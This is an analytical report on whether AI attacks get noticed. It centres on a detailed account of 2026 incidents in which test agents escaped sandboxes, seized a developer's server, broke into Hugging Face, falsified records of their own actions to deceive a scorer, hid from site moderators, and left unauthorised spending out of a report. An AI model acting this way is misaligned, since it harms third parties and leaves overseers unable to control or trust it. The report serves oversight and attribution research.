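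In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 defended two simulated networks against AI attackers. In one, which the attacker had previously taken over, it kept the attacker from compromising any machines. In the other, the attacker still got in, but took 12 hours and 9 minutes instead of 4 hours and 11 minutes and compromised six machines instead of 11. The defender also made a mistake that human security teams make. It changed the stolen passwords but left the monitoring system that recorded the changes unprotected, which created a shared weakness because the attacker could find the new passwords there.

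Some of the blocked attackers went on to attack the infrastructure that ran the exercise. This fits the idea that strong defences can push an AI system into more alarming behaviour, although an attacker in an exercise has been told to attack and loses nothing if caught.

### Whether speed exposes an AI intruder

Fast attacks leave defenders less time to respond. Often one criminal group breaks in and another carries out the damaging attack. Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's break-in and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It advises companies to treat even minor alarms as urgent, since the second group may already have access if someone reads the alarm an hour later.

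A fast intruder may also be easier to notice, because few employees work through dozens of machines in an afternoon. The table shows the chances of noticing an attack and of stopping it separately, assuming that the attack has 32 equal steps, alarms are independent, and defenders need a fixed time after the first alarm to shut the intruder out. The figures are invented, except for the 20 hours, which is the institute's estimate for a human expert, and the four hours, which is close to the attacker's time without a defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

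| Length of attack | Time defenders need | Chance of an alarm per step | Attack sets off an alarm | Defenders stop it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 4 hours | 5% | 81% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 5% | 81% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 10% | 97% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 30 minutes | 10% | 97% | 95% |

In the third row, the faster attack is easier to notice but still always finishes before defenders respond. This doesn't support the hardening claim, which requires attempts to be noticed and to fail. In the last row, defenders can regain the advantage by responding faster, which probably means letting software shut out a suspected intruder without waiting for a person. A company that does this will sometimes lock out its own staff because of a false alarm.

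An AI's developer may see an intrusion that the victims miss. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. The developer's monitoring no longer provides this extra layer of defence if a system copies itself to servers the developer does not control. Only real incidents, such as the break-in by AI agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, test the developer's monitoring and the victim's defences together.

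An AI system could also work slowly, spreading 32 steps over two months as spies do, so that defenders have fewer unusual events to notice on any one day. A system that expects its developers to replace it next week cannot wait that long. If Ferguson-Walter is right that time pressure makes attackers less cautious, the premature attempts that the hardening claim predicts should be easier to see than attempts by systems that can wait.

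## What the AI agent intrusions of 2026 showed about detection

The AI Security Institute's test networks had no defenders, but in 2026 AI agents, models that use tools such as a command line to carry out tasks on their own, broke into real networks. OpenAI told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that the most serious case to date was the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

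### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access, but could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

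In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced the behaviour to May. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents were using the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this around then.

On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning activity, and responders traced it to the test and found the agents' message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reported that, according to a November lawsuit by California's attorney general, the company took the activity for part of the evaluation. Staff who are testing a model's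 hacking skills can explain nearly any hacking they see as part of the test.

The agents used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July, and responders discovered only then that agents had taken it over. The responders rebuilt the server, closed the flaws they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how much the agents were communicating.

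Agents had regained internet access by 8 July, this time through a previously unknown flaw. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests, and found login credentials that some of its users had exposed online. Early on 11 July they got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal credentials, and within twelve hours they were running their own commands on those servers. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

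Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July. Three days later it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which credits the discovery to a system that uses language models to pick out real threats among security alerts. By then the company had worked out that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, but not which model it ran on or whose it was. The intrusion had lasted over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

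OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network, but staff did not connect it to the Hugging Face intrusion. Agents then read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alarm.

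The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it had already cancelled two of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part on 21 July. Reuters had reported that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained and disclosed it. OpenAI says the Reuters account contains inaccuracies but, according to CTech, has not specified them. OpenAI's own chronology puts the events in the same order.

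### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

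OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found the new message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had a task they could not complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

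Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers for all their tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had got each answer. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the answers would have earned full marks, but the agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions, though in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

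The agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, so that a record could contain one command while the agent ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the records, always as small, obvious trials. When agents gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not people. But a false record would mislead a human investigator just as well, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out having missed subtler falsification.

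Their inquiry also did not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although Wijk and colleagues say that any removal important to their conclusions is marked with a note. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

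### Who noticed the other incidents

eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported on 30 July that OpenAI's agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts at four services besides Hugging Face during the same incident. On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

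Anthropic conceded that watching the test logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. It later told CTech that it did have such monitoring, but that a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left it unprepared for this kind of event. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its testing partners had found cases in which its models went beyond the limits of a test.

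Some targets noticed the agents' activity without knowing that AI agents were behind it. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the moderators of a German wiki deleted pages that OpenAI's agents were using to pass messages, and that the agents worked around the deletions and hid from the site's operators. The episode became public in September. Agents also left data for one another in comments on a chemistry teacher's website and on the personal sites of Polish technology workers. In *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, Hale (2026) reported on activity that lasted three months. An operator who found a strange comment or a burst of automated requests would have little reason to suspect an AI system that had escaped from a test.

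OpenAI then began to publish incidents in batches. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first batch on 17 September. By 1 October the company had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (Slashdot, 2026). On 16 October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI had rated two of them "critical", but it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

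An agent's own account of its work cannot replace monitoring. Ofonagoro's *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (2026) described a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, so no outsider could have noticed anything. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects that training the model to resist malicious instructions caused the behaviour, but said it was uncertain.

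The table gives the delays for the incidents with usable dates. The times run from the start of the agents' activity and are approximate.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time until someone noticed | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations, from April | Unclear, but not live monitoring | Up to 4 months | 3–4 months |
| Agents leave notes on OpenAI's server, 12 May | A team at OpenAI | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
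| Agents use a German wiki, by June | The wiki's moderators | Unclear | At least 10 weeks |
| Agents take over OpenAI's server, 26 June | OpenAI's responders, after an outage | 9 days | Up to 9 weeks |
| Agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face's monitoring | 2 days | 5 days (10 for OpenAI's role) |
| Agents regain control of OpenAI's rebuilt server, 13 July | OpenAI's monitoring | 6 days | Up to 6 weeks |
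| Agent leaves its sandbox in training, 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | Minutes | 5 days |

Hugging Face, which was defending a live service, found the intruders faster than OpenAI usually found them in its own research environment. This was partly because OpenAI monitored its experiments, including those with its most persistent model, less closely than the models it sold. OpenAI later tested its automatic reviewer, a model that checks another model's risky actions before they happen, on records from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each test run.

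Two days is also well below Mandiant's median for all intrusions, and even further below its median for spies. But these agents were more conspicuous than spies, with hundreds attacking at once and more than 17,000 actions recorded by Hugging Face. Even so, they had copied its source code by the early hours of 13 July. Hugging Face also did little to defeat the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, most of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. If those agents had continued, Hugging Face would have faced a much larger force when it began to respond.

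The September escape is the best evidence that hardening improves detection. OpenAI had tightened its sandboxes and monitoring by then, and it noticed the agent within minutes, after taking nine days to discover the June takeover. This account comes from California's complaint, which no court has tested. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint also alleges that nothing stopped the training run automatically, and that it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

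The table can include only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times and had made 27 of these cases public. These were not necessarily successful attacks, but about two-thirds of the cases the company knew of were still not public four months after the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents, across several developers, in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

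### Whether these were premature takeover attempts

Agents did much of what a takeover would require. They escaped confinement, collected credentials, organised themselves without human direction and gained administrator control over part of the infrastructure of their developer, OpenAI. People found out and could still stop them. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it as a significant loss of control, because agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. People who expect weak systems to reveal themselves can cite these events.

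The agents' aims support the opposite conclusion, since neither investigation found that they wanted lasting control. One of the main coordinating agents hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to its test, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Agents that lost their access on 13 July mostly waited, or told the others that a credential had stopped working. On 19 July agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems, but minutes before responders began stopping the tests, agents were still working on a test task, which they solved. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

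The hardening claim's explanation for an early attempt doesn't apply to these agents, because they weren't aiming to take control. They broke the rules because they had impossible tasks and a lot of time. OpenAI found that the longer a model could work on a task, the more likely it was to join the message board.

The evidence does support a narrower claim, that barriers provoke rule-breaking. OpenAI found that models in training were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. The agent that left a note in May would have had no reason to do so if it could have downloaded its file. Similarly, in the exercise, attackers that were blocked turned against the infrastructure running it. Such barriers reveal systems that are determined to finish a task, whether or not they would ever want power.

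Some of the agents' behaviour also bears on whether systems wait, act now or leave the work to a successor. Some agents had little working time left or believed they had already spoiled their own score. Other agents recruited them to run experiments likely to ruin their remaining chances, and they took the risks, as the timing models would predict for systems with little to lose. The agent that founded the message board gave its notes to a newer copy that had the same task and much more time. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator control.

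Carlsmith's hypothetical GPT-6 would deliberately leave hidden weaknesses for GPT-8 to use. In July, something similar happened within two weeks, apparently without a plan. This weakens the case for expecting early takeover attempts, because a system that can pass its progress to a successor has less reason to risk an attempt of its own.

The incidents give less clear evidence about whether people would notice a system that does want control. Investigators could establish the agents' motives because the agents stated them plainly in their reasoning and made little effort to disguise it. Some agents wondered whether anyone logged their thoughts, but carried on. A system planning a takeover would have good reason to be more careful, and the agents on the German wiki had already begun to hide from people to protect a message board.

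Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They could not run the internal model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers no longer had access to it either. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. Until someone does that for the July agents, the evidence that they were not seeking control comes from a single set of circumstances, in which they were pursuing a test score.

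## Telling a misaligned AI from a human attacker or a software fault

After the Hugging Face intrusion, only OpenAI's records could establish whose AI system was responsible and what it was trying to do. Investigators of a future incident may not have access to such records. Before concluding that a misaligned AI tried to take control, they have to determine whether an AI was involved, whether a person was directing it, and whether it pursued a goal that nobody gave it.

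If a criminal tells an AI to rob a bank, the criminal chose the goal. OpenAI's staff set a test for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody told the agents to break into another company, and people still disagree about whether they had a goal of their own. If an AI writes a faulty update that shuts down a power station, an AI was involved but there was no attack.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it | How it can mislead |
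|---|---|---|---|
| Was an AI involved? | Activity faster than a person could manage, commands that match a model's output | The victim, the AI's developer | Ordinary scripts are fast too |
| Was a person directing it? | Instructions the AI received, account and payment records | The developer, cloud companies, banks | Attackers use stolen accounts and hired helpers |
| Did it pursue a goal nobody gave it? | The model's written reasoning, training records, reruns under different instructions | The developer | The reasoning may be incomplete or false |

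Victims can often answer the first question from their own logs. The developer holds almost all the evidence on the third, and may also have the most to lose from the answer. If the attacker runs a freely downloadable model on private computers, the developer has no logs of what it did.

Written reasoning is the most direct evidence of what an AI was trying to do, but it is incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When the hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its reasoning mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. The July agents also ran small tests of falsifying their own records, which gives investigators another reason to compare the reasoning with what the system did.

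### Forged clues

Investigators have faced similar problems with human hackers. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued that attribution is a matter of degree, and that its quality depends on the investigators' skill, time and resources and on the attacker's mistakes. They divided the work into three levels. Technical analysts establish how an attack worked, others reconstruct the wider operation and the kind of attacker behind it, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why.

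The last judgement often depends on asking who would benefit. If intruders steal the plans for a fighter aircraft, a rival air force is a reasonable suspect. This works less well for an AI seeking control, because it would probably start by collecting money, passwords and computing power, which criminals also want.

Attackers can also plant false evidence. In February 2018 the malicious program Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Pyeongchang Winter Olympics, knocking out the Wi-Fi and the official website. Analysts found features that pointed to North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers. One clue that seemed strong was a hidden record of the tools used to build the program, which matched a record in earlier North Korean software. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that the record did not fit the code around it, so somebody had copied it in. American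 prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack in October 2020, 32 months after the ceremony.

Kaspersky caught the forgery because the forgers made a mistake. A more careful forgery might have left North Korea as the leading suspect. Even with the mistake, formal charges took more than two and a half years, which is longer than most AI models stay in use.

### When the developer has the evidence

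Anthropic had much better evidence about GTG-1002, its name for the Chinese state-sponsored espionage group that misused Claude Code in 2025. Anthropic could see the accounts, the instructions and the model's responses, while a victim would have seen only an intrusion. It answered all three questions in its November 2025 report. Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, at perhaps four to six points in each operation. They had persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate tests for a security company, so the goal of breaking in came from them.

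Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the network addresses and file signatures that others would need to check much of its account of the attack. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. An AI's own record of an attack can therefore be wrong even when the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

In the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, one sign of AI was how fast the attacker produced new code. Gambit Security, an Israeli security company, also found records of the attacker's conversations with Claude. These contained a person's instructions, so they helped to show both that AI was used and that a human was directing it. A more careful person, or a careful AI, would have deleted this evidence. Some Mexican authorities still denied that anyone had broken into their systems.

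A biological attack would be harder to trace. Scientists still disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began, and a pathogen designed with an AI's help might look no different from one designed without it. Investigators could learn of the AI's part from its developer's records only if the developer had kept them, searched them and shared the result. A person who spread the work over several accounts and models would make that search much harder.

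### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 many people suspected that an attack had caused a series of outages, but the evidence pointed to ordinary faults. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the country for more than four hours because radar and communications had become unreliable. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the September 2001 attacks, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). On 16 November customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble reaching their accounts, and United Airlines delayed flights because of a fault in a system that calculates aircraft weight. A classified network at the National Security Agency reportedly failed on 17 November.

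Travellers interviewed in the Los Angeles Times' *Is everything just broken?* (2026) wondered whether there had been a cyberattack, and one said she did not necessarily believe the government's account. On 16 November the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert blamed "SI", meaning superintelligence. The expert's theory, as reported in *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark* (Backus, 2026), was that programs able to write and repair their own code were causing unintended changes elsewhere. That would be a software fault caused by an AI, but people who heard only the word "superintelligence" could easily have thought it was something much worse.

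Mullin said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack. He cited the government's cybersecurity agency, which had seen no suspicious traffic and thought the incidents unrelated, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). He also mentioned that nobody had claimed responsibility. The lack of a claim is some evidence against an extortion gang, which needs its victims to know what it has done, but almost none against a misaligned AI, which would try to stay hidden.

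The table gives the explanations as they stood on 1 December.

| Outage | First explanation | Latest explanation | Source of the latest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–14 November | A fault in an earlier network upgrade | A dormant Windows defect, exposed when several routine conditions coincided | Microsoft's report of 20 November |
| FAA, 13 November | An upgrade that overloaded old equipment | A technician forced through a router installation on a faulty fibre line | Preliminary findings, presented to Congress on 1 December |
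| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug in the bank's own hardware system | The same | The bank's spokesman |

Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July update for the servers that handle incoming connections. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that load tests missed it because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was less severe. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists the three conditions that triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to others, which then failed in the same way. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

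From the outside, this would have looked much like a malicious program spreading from machine to machine. The FAA's fault also looked like an attack. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. It also reports that work in Arkansas seemed to trigger trouble in Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The instability reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Attackers who flood a network to disable it produce a similar pattern.

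The FAA's account has changed during its investigation. Its head, Bryan Bedford, testified that a technician tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. On 13 November, he said, the technician forced the installation through without realising that the main fibre line was faulty, and the router flooded the network through a backup copper line. The contractor, L3Harris, instead emphasises an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither account involves an intruder or an AI. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that the FAA is still evaluating its findings and that a router caused a similar problem in 2009.

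Microsoft said that its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" before it published a full account of the cause, according to ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage* (2026). The full account also ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). JPMorgan Chase's explanation is much less detailed. In Associated Press' *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026), the bank's spokesman says that the bug was not cyber-related and affected only Chase's own systems, but does not say how the bank found the bug.

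AI might have contributed indirectly to these outages. At a hearing on 18 November, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that advances in computing were leading people to patch and upgrade systems more often (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). He suggested that this made failures more likely, particularly where old and new equipment shared a network. Neither he nor the companies showed that more frequent patching and upgrading had caused any of the outages. An FBI official said there was no sign of malicious activity in any of them.

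The number of outages in one week also made people suspicious, and Mullin said he did not always believe in coincidences. If incidents large enough to make national news happened independently, at an average rate of one a week, the chance of five or more in any given week would be about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 17%. Reporters also look harder for failures after a big one, so a fault that would normally get little attention is reported as part of a series.

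### How much the evidence should change the odds

The outages looked a little like attacks, but ordinary faults are far more common than attacks by misaligned AI. To combine these facts, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under another.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a "rogue AI" is an AI pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, without a person directing it. Suppose an investigator initially thinks that one in 100 serious incidents is caused by a rogue AI, which is odds of 1 to 99. Logs then show rapid activity that adapts to each obstacle, which is eight times as likely when a rogue AI is responsible as when something else is. The odds become 8 to 99, a probability of about 7%.

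The factor of eight could come from a mixture of causes like this:

| Cause | Incidents out of 100 | Chance of rapid, adaptive activity | Chance of this cause once investigators see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 1 | 80% | 7% |
| Person directing an AI | 9 | 80% | 67% |
| Person without an AI, or a fault | 90 | 3% | 25% |

The activity is good evidence that an AI was involved, since the first two rows now add up to about 75%. But it doesn't help distinguish a rogue AI from one directed by a person, and it becomes weaker evidence of a rogue AI as more criminals use AI. If people directing AI systems caused 49 incidents in 100 and the last row fell to 50, the same activity would raise the chance of a rogue AI from 1% to only about 2%.

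Suppose the developer then finds logs that match the attack, from a run in which nobody had asked the AI to attack anything. Suppose also that such a match is 200 times more likely if a rogue AI is responsible than if not, even among incidents that already show rapid activity. The odds of a rogue AI then rise from 8:99 to 1,600:99, a probability of about 94%.

The factor of 200 depends on how rarely a false match occurs. It would be right if the developer found matching logs in 60% of incidents caused by a rogue AI and 0.3% of other incidents. If forgeries or the developer's mistakes raised the second figure to 2%, the factor would drop to 30 and the final probability of a rogue AI to about 71%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thought a rogue AI caused only one incident in 1,000 would reach about 62% instead of 94% from the same evidence.

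A search that finds no matching logs is much less informative. On the original figures, it would lower the chance of a rogue AI from about 7% to 3%, because the developer would miss 40% of real cases. If the developer published matching logs only half the times it found them, the lack of published logs would lower the chance only to about 5%. Requiring developers to let outside investigators search their logs could therefore make a clean result more reassuring and a real warning easier to confirm.

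### Gone rogue, or badly instructed

Even with complete records, people may disagree about whether an AI pursued a goal that nobody gave it. Some say that agents that behave as OpenAI's did in July have gone rogue. Others say such agents are following a badly specified goal, because their developers rewarded results and persistence without setting the limits a human employee would have understood.

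AI researchers have long known about badly specified goals. In 2016 OpenAI described a system it had trained on a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to win races, but they rewarded it for points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. The boat learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

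Other unwanted goals arise even when the training reward is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the system often ran past it to the far end. It had learned to go there, although it had never been rewarded for reaching the far end without the coin. Writing better instructions would not have corrected this.

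The July agents partly fit both accounts. The test was faulty because it gave them impossible tasks. But their efforts to fool a scorer suggest they understood what the testers would object to and carried on, so the problem was not just that nobody had spelled out the rules.

Part of the disagreement is about words, because a system that learned from a badly written reward can still be misaligned on the definition used here. Investigators most need to find out whether the behaviour would stop if someone corrected the instructions. They could rerun the same model with solvable tasks and an explicit ban on touching outside systems. If the attacks stopped, even when the model had no sign that anyone was watching, a bad specification would be the better explanation. If the model kept attacking and hid it better, the problem would lie in the goals it had learned.

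The right response depends on the cause. A company that has written a bad test should rewrite it and check its other tests. If a model learned an unwanted goal during training, other products trained in the same way may have it too, and a rewritten test could hide the problem. Calling every such incident "rogue" suggests that nobody could have prevented it, and draws attention away from the people who chose the reward and switched off the safeguards.

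The distinction also affects how people judge hardening. Stronger barriers might produce more incidents like those of July without revealing any system that seeks power. If investigators counted these incidents as premature takeover attempts, they would conclude that dangerous systems reliably reveal themselves. Better tests would then stop the incidents, and people might take their absence as evidence that no dangerous system remained.

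### AI systems that imitate or hire people

A misaligned AI could try to look like a human attacker. It could work during office hours in a foreign time zone, make typing mistakes and reuse the tools of a known criminal gang, which security companies describe in public reports. In the invented figures above, 10% of incidents not caused by a rogue AI involve rapid activity. If rogue AIs slowed down so often that only 10% of their attacks involved rapid activity, speed would no longer help investigators identify them.

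Disguising its actions as a human attack or a software fault takes a misaligned AI time and limits what it can do each day. A system that strikes early because it expects to lose its chance has less time for disguise, so its attempt should be easier to attribute to the AI than a patient one. This supports the claim that hardened defences would lead to early attempts that get caught, but only for systems that are in a hurry.

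An AI could also pay people to act for it. In an exercise that testers set up before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker did not know that the customer was an AI. Someone hired to collect a package or plug a device into an office network might not know either. Police who caught that person would have a suspect, a payment and a plausible motive, and might stop there. To discover that an AI had hired the person, they would have to trace the money and the instructions further back.

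People could also falsely blame an AI for their own attacks. A government caught breaking into a foreign power grid might say that its AI had exceeded its orders, and after the events of 2026 many people would find that believable. If the AI ran on a commercial service, the developer's records of its instructions could expose the lie, but if it ran on the government's own computers, only that government would have the records.

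## Why organisations discount near misses

Even if investigators establish that a misaligned AI attacked something, the people in charge may decide that the danger is small because the attack failed. Engineers and managers have often reasoned this way about near misses, events in which luck prevented a disaster. A near miss shows that something went wrong, but people who want to carry on can also take it as proof that the system handles problems well.

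### Challenger

The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch either ring.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes how NASA and Thiokol, which built the boosters, came to accept damage to the O-ring seals.

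| Date | What engineers found | How the shuttle came to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a main O-ring | No review before the next flight discussed it |
| February 1984 | Damage to main rings in both boosters | A calculation put the worst possible damage at 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past main rings and heated a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
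| April 1985 | A main ring had burned by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had burned too | A manager made the problem a formal bar to launching, then waived the bar for every later flight |
| October 1985 to January 1986 | Damage on three flights in a row | NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's last launch, which the managers later called an error |

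Engineers calculated the limit of 0.090 inches after the damage had appeared. When a ring in the rocket's nozzle burned by nearly twice that much, managers blamed a leak test that had used too little air pressure, and raised the pressure. But the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As the test pressure rose in two steps, the share of flights with nozzle-ring trouble went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

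Some engineers did object. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if nobody fixed the joint. In October a colleague began a memo about the delays with the word "HELP!"

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard for judging the next one. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan argues that NASA's managers made a disastrous mistake but were not guilty of misconduct.

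In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings looked harmless at the time. After a flight with a damaged O-ring, the next flights often had little or no damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The cold-weather damage of January 1985 seemed unlikely to happen again because such cold is rare in Florida. Once damage became common, it seemed to confirm that the joint was behaving as predicted.

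The safe flights before Challenger were weaker evidence than they seemed. If each launch had carried a one-in-20 chance of losing the shuttle, NASA would still have had a 29% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers looked only at the flights with O-ring damage and saw no link with temperature. The Rogers Commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on only three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300. Challenger's O-rings were at about 31°F when it launched.

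Accounts differ on whether better reporting would have saved Challenger. The Rogers Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch did not know the recent history of problems with the O-rings, and would very probably have waited if they had. Vaughan argues that everyone at NASA knew about the problem, and that the trouble was how they had come to define the risk. The Commission's findings partly support Vaughan. In August 1985, Thiokol gave NASA headquarters a briefing that listed the damage and recommended continuing to fly. The Commission thought this briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

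A law requiring AI companies to report incidents may therefore achieve little if each report includes the company's own reassurances about the incident.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle in much the same way. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry, and seven more people died.

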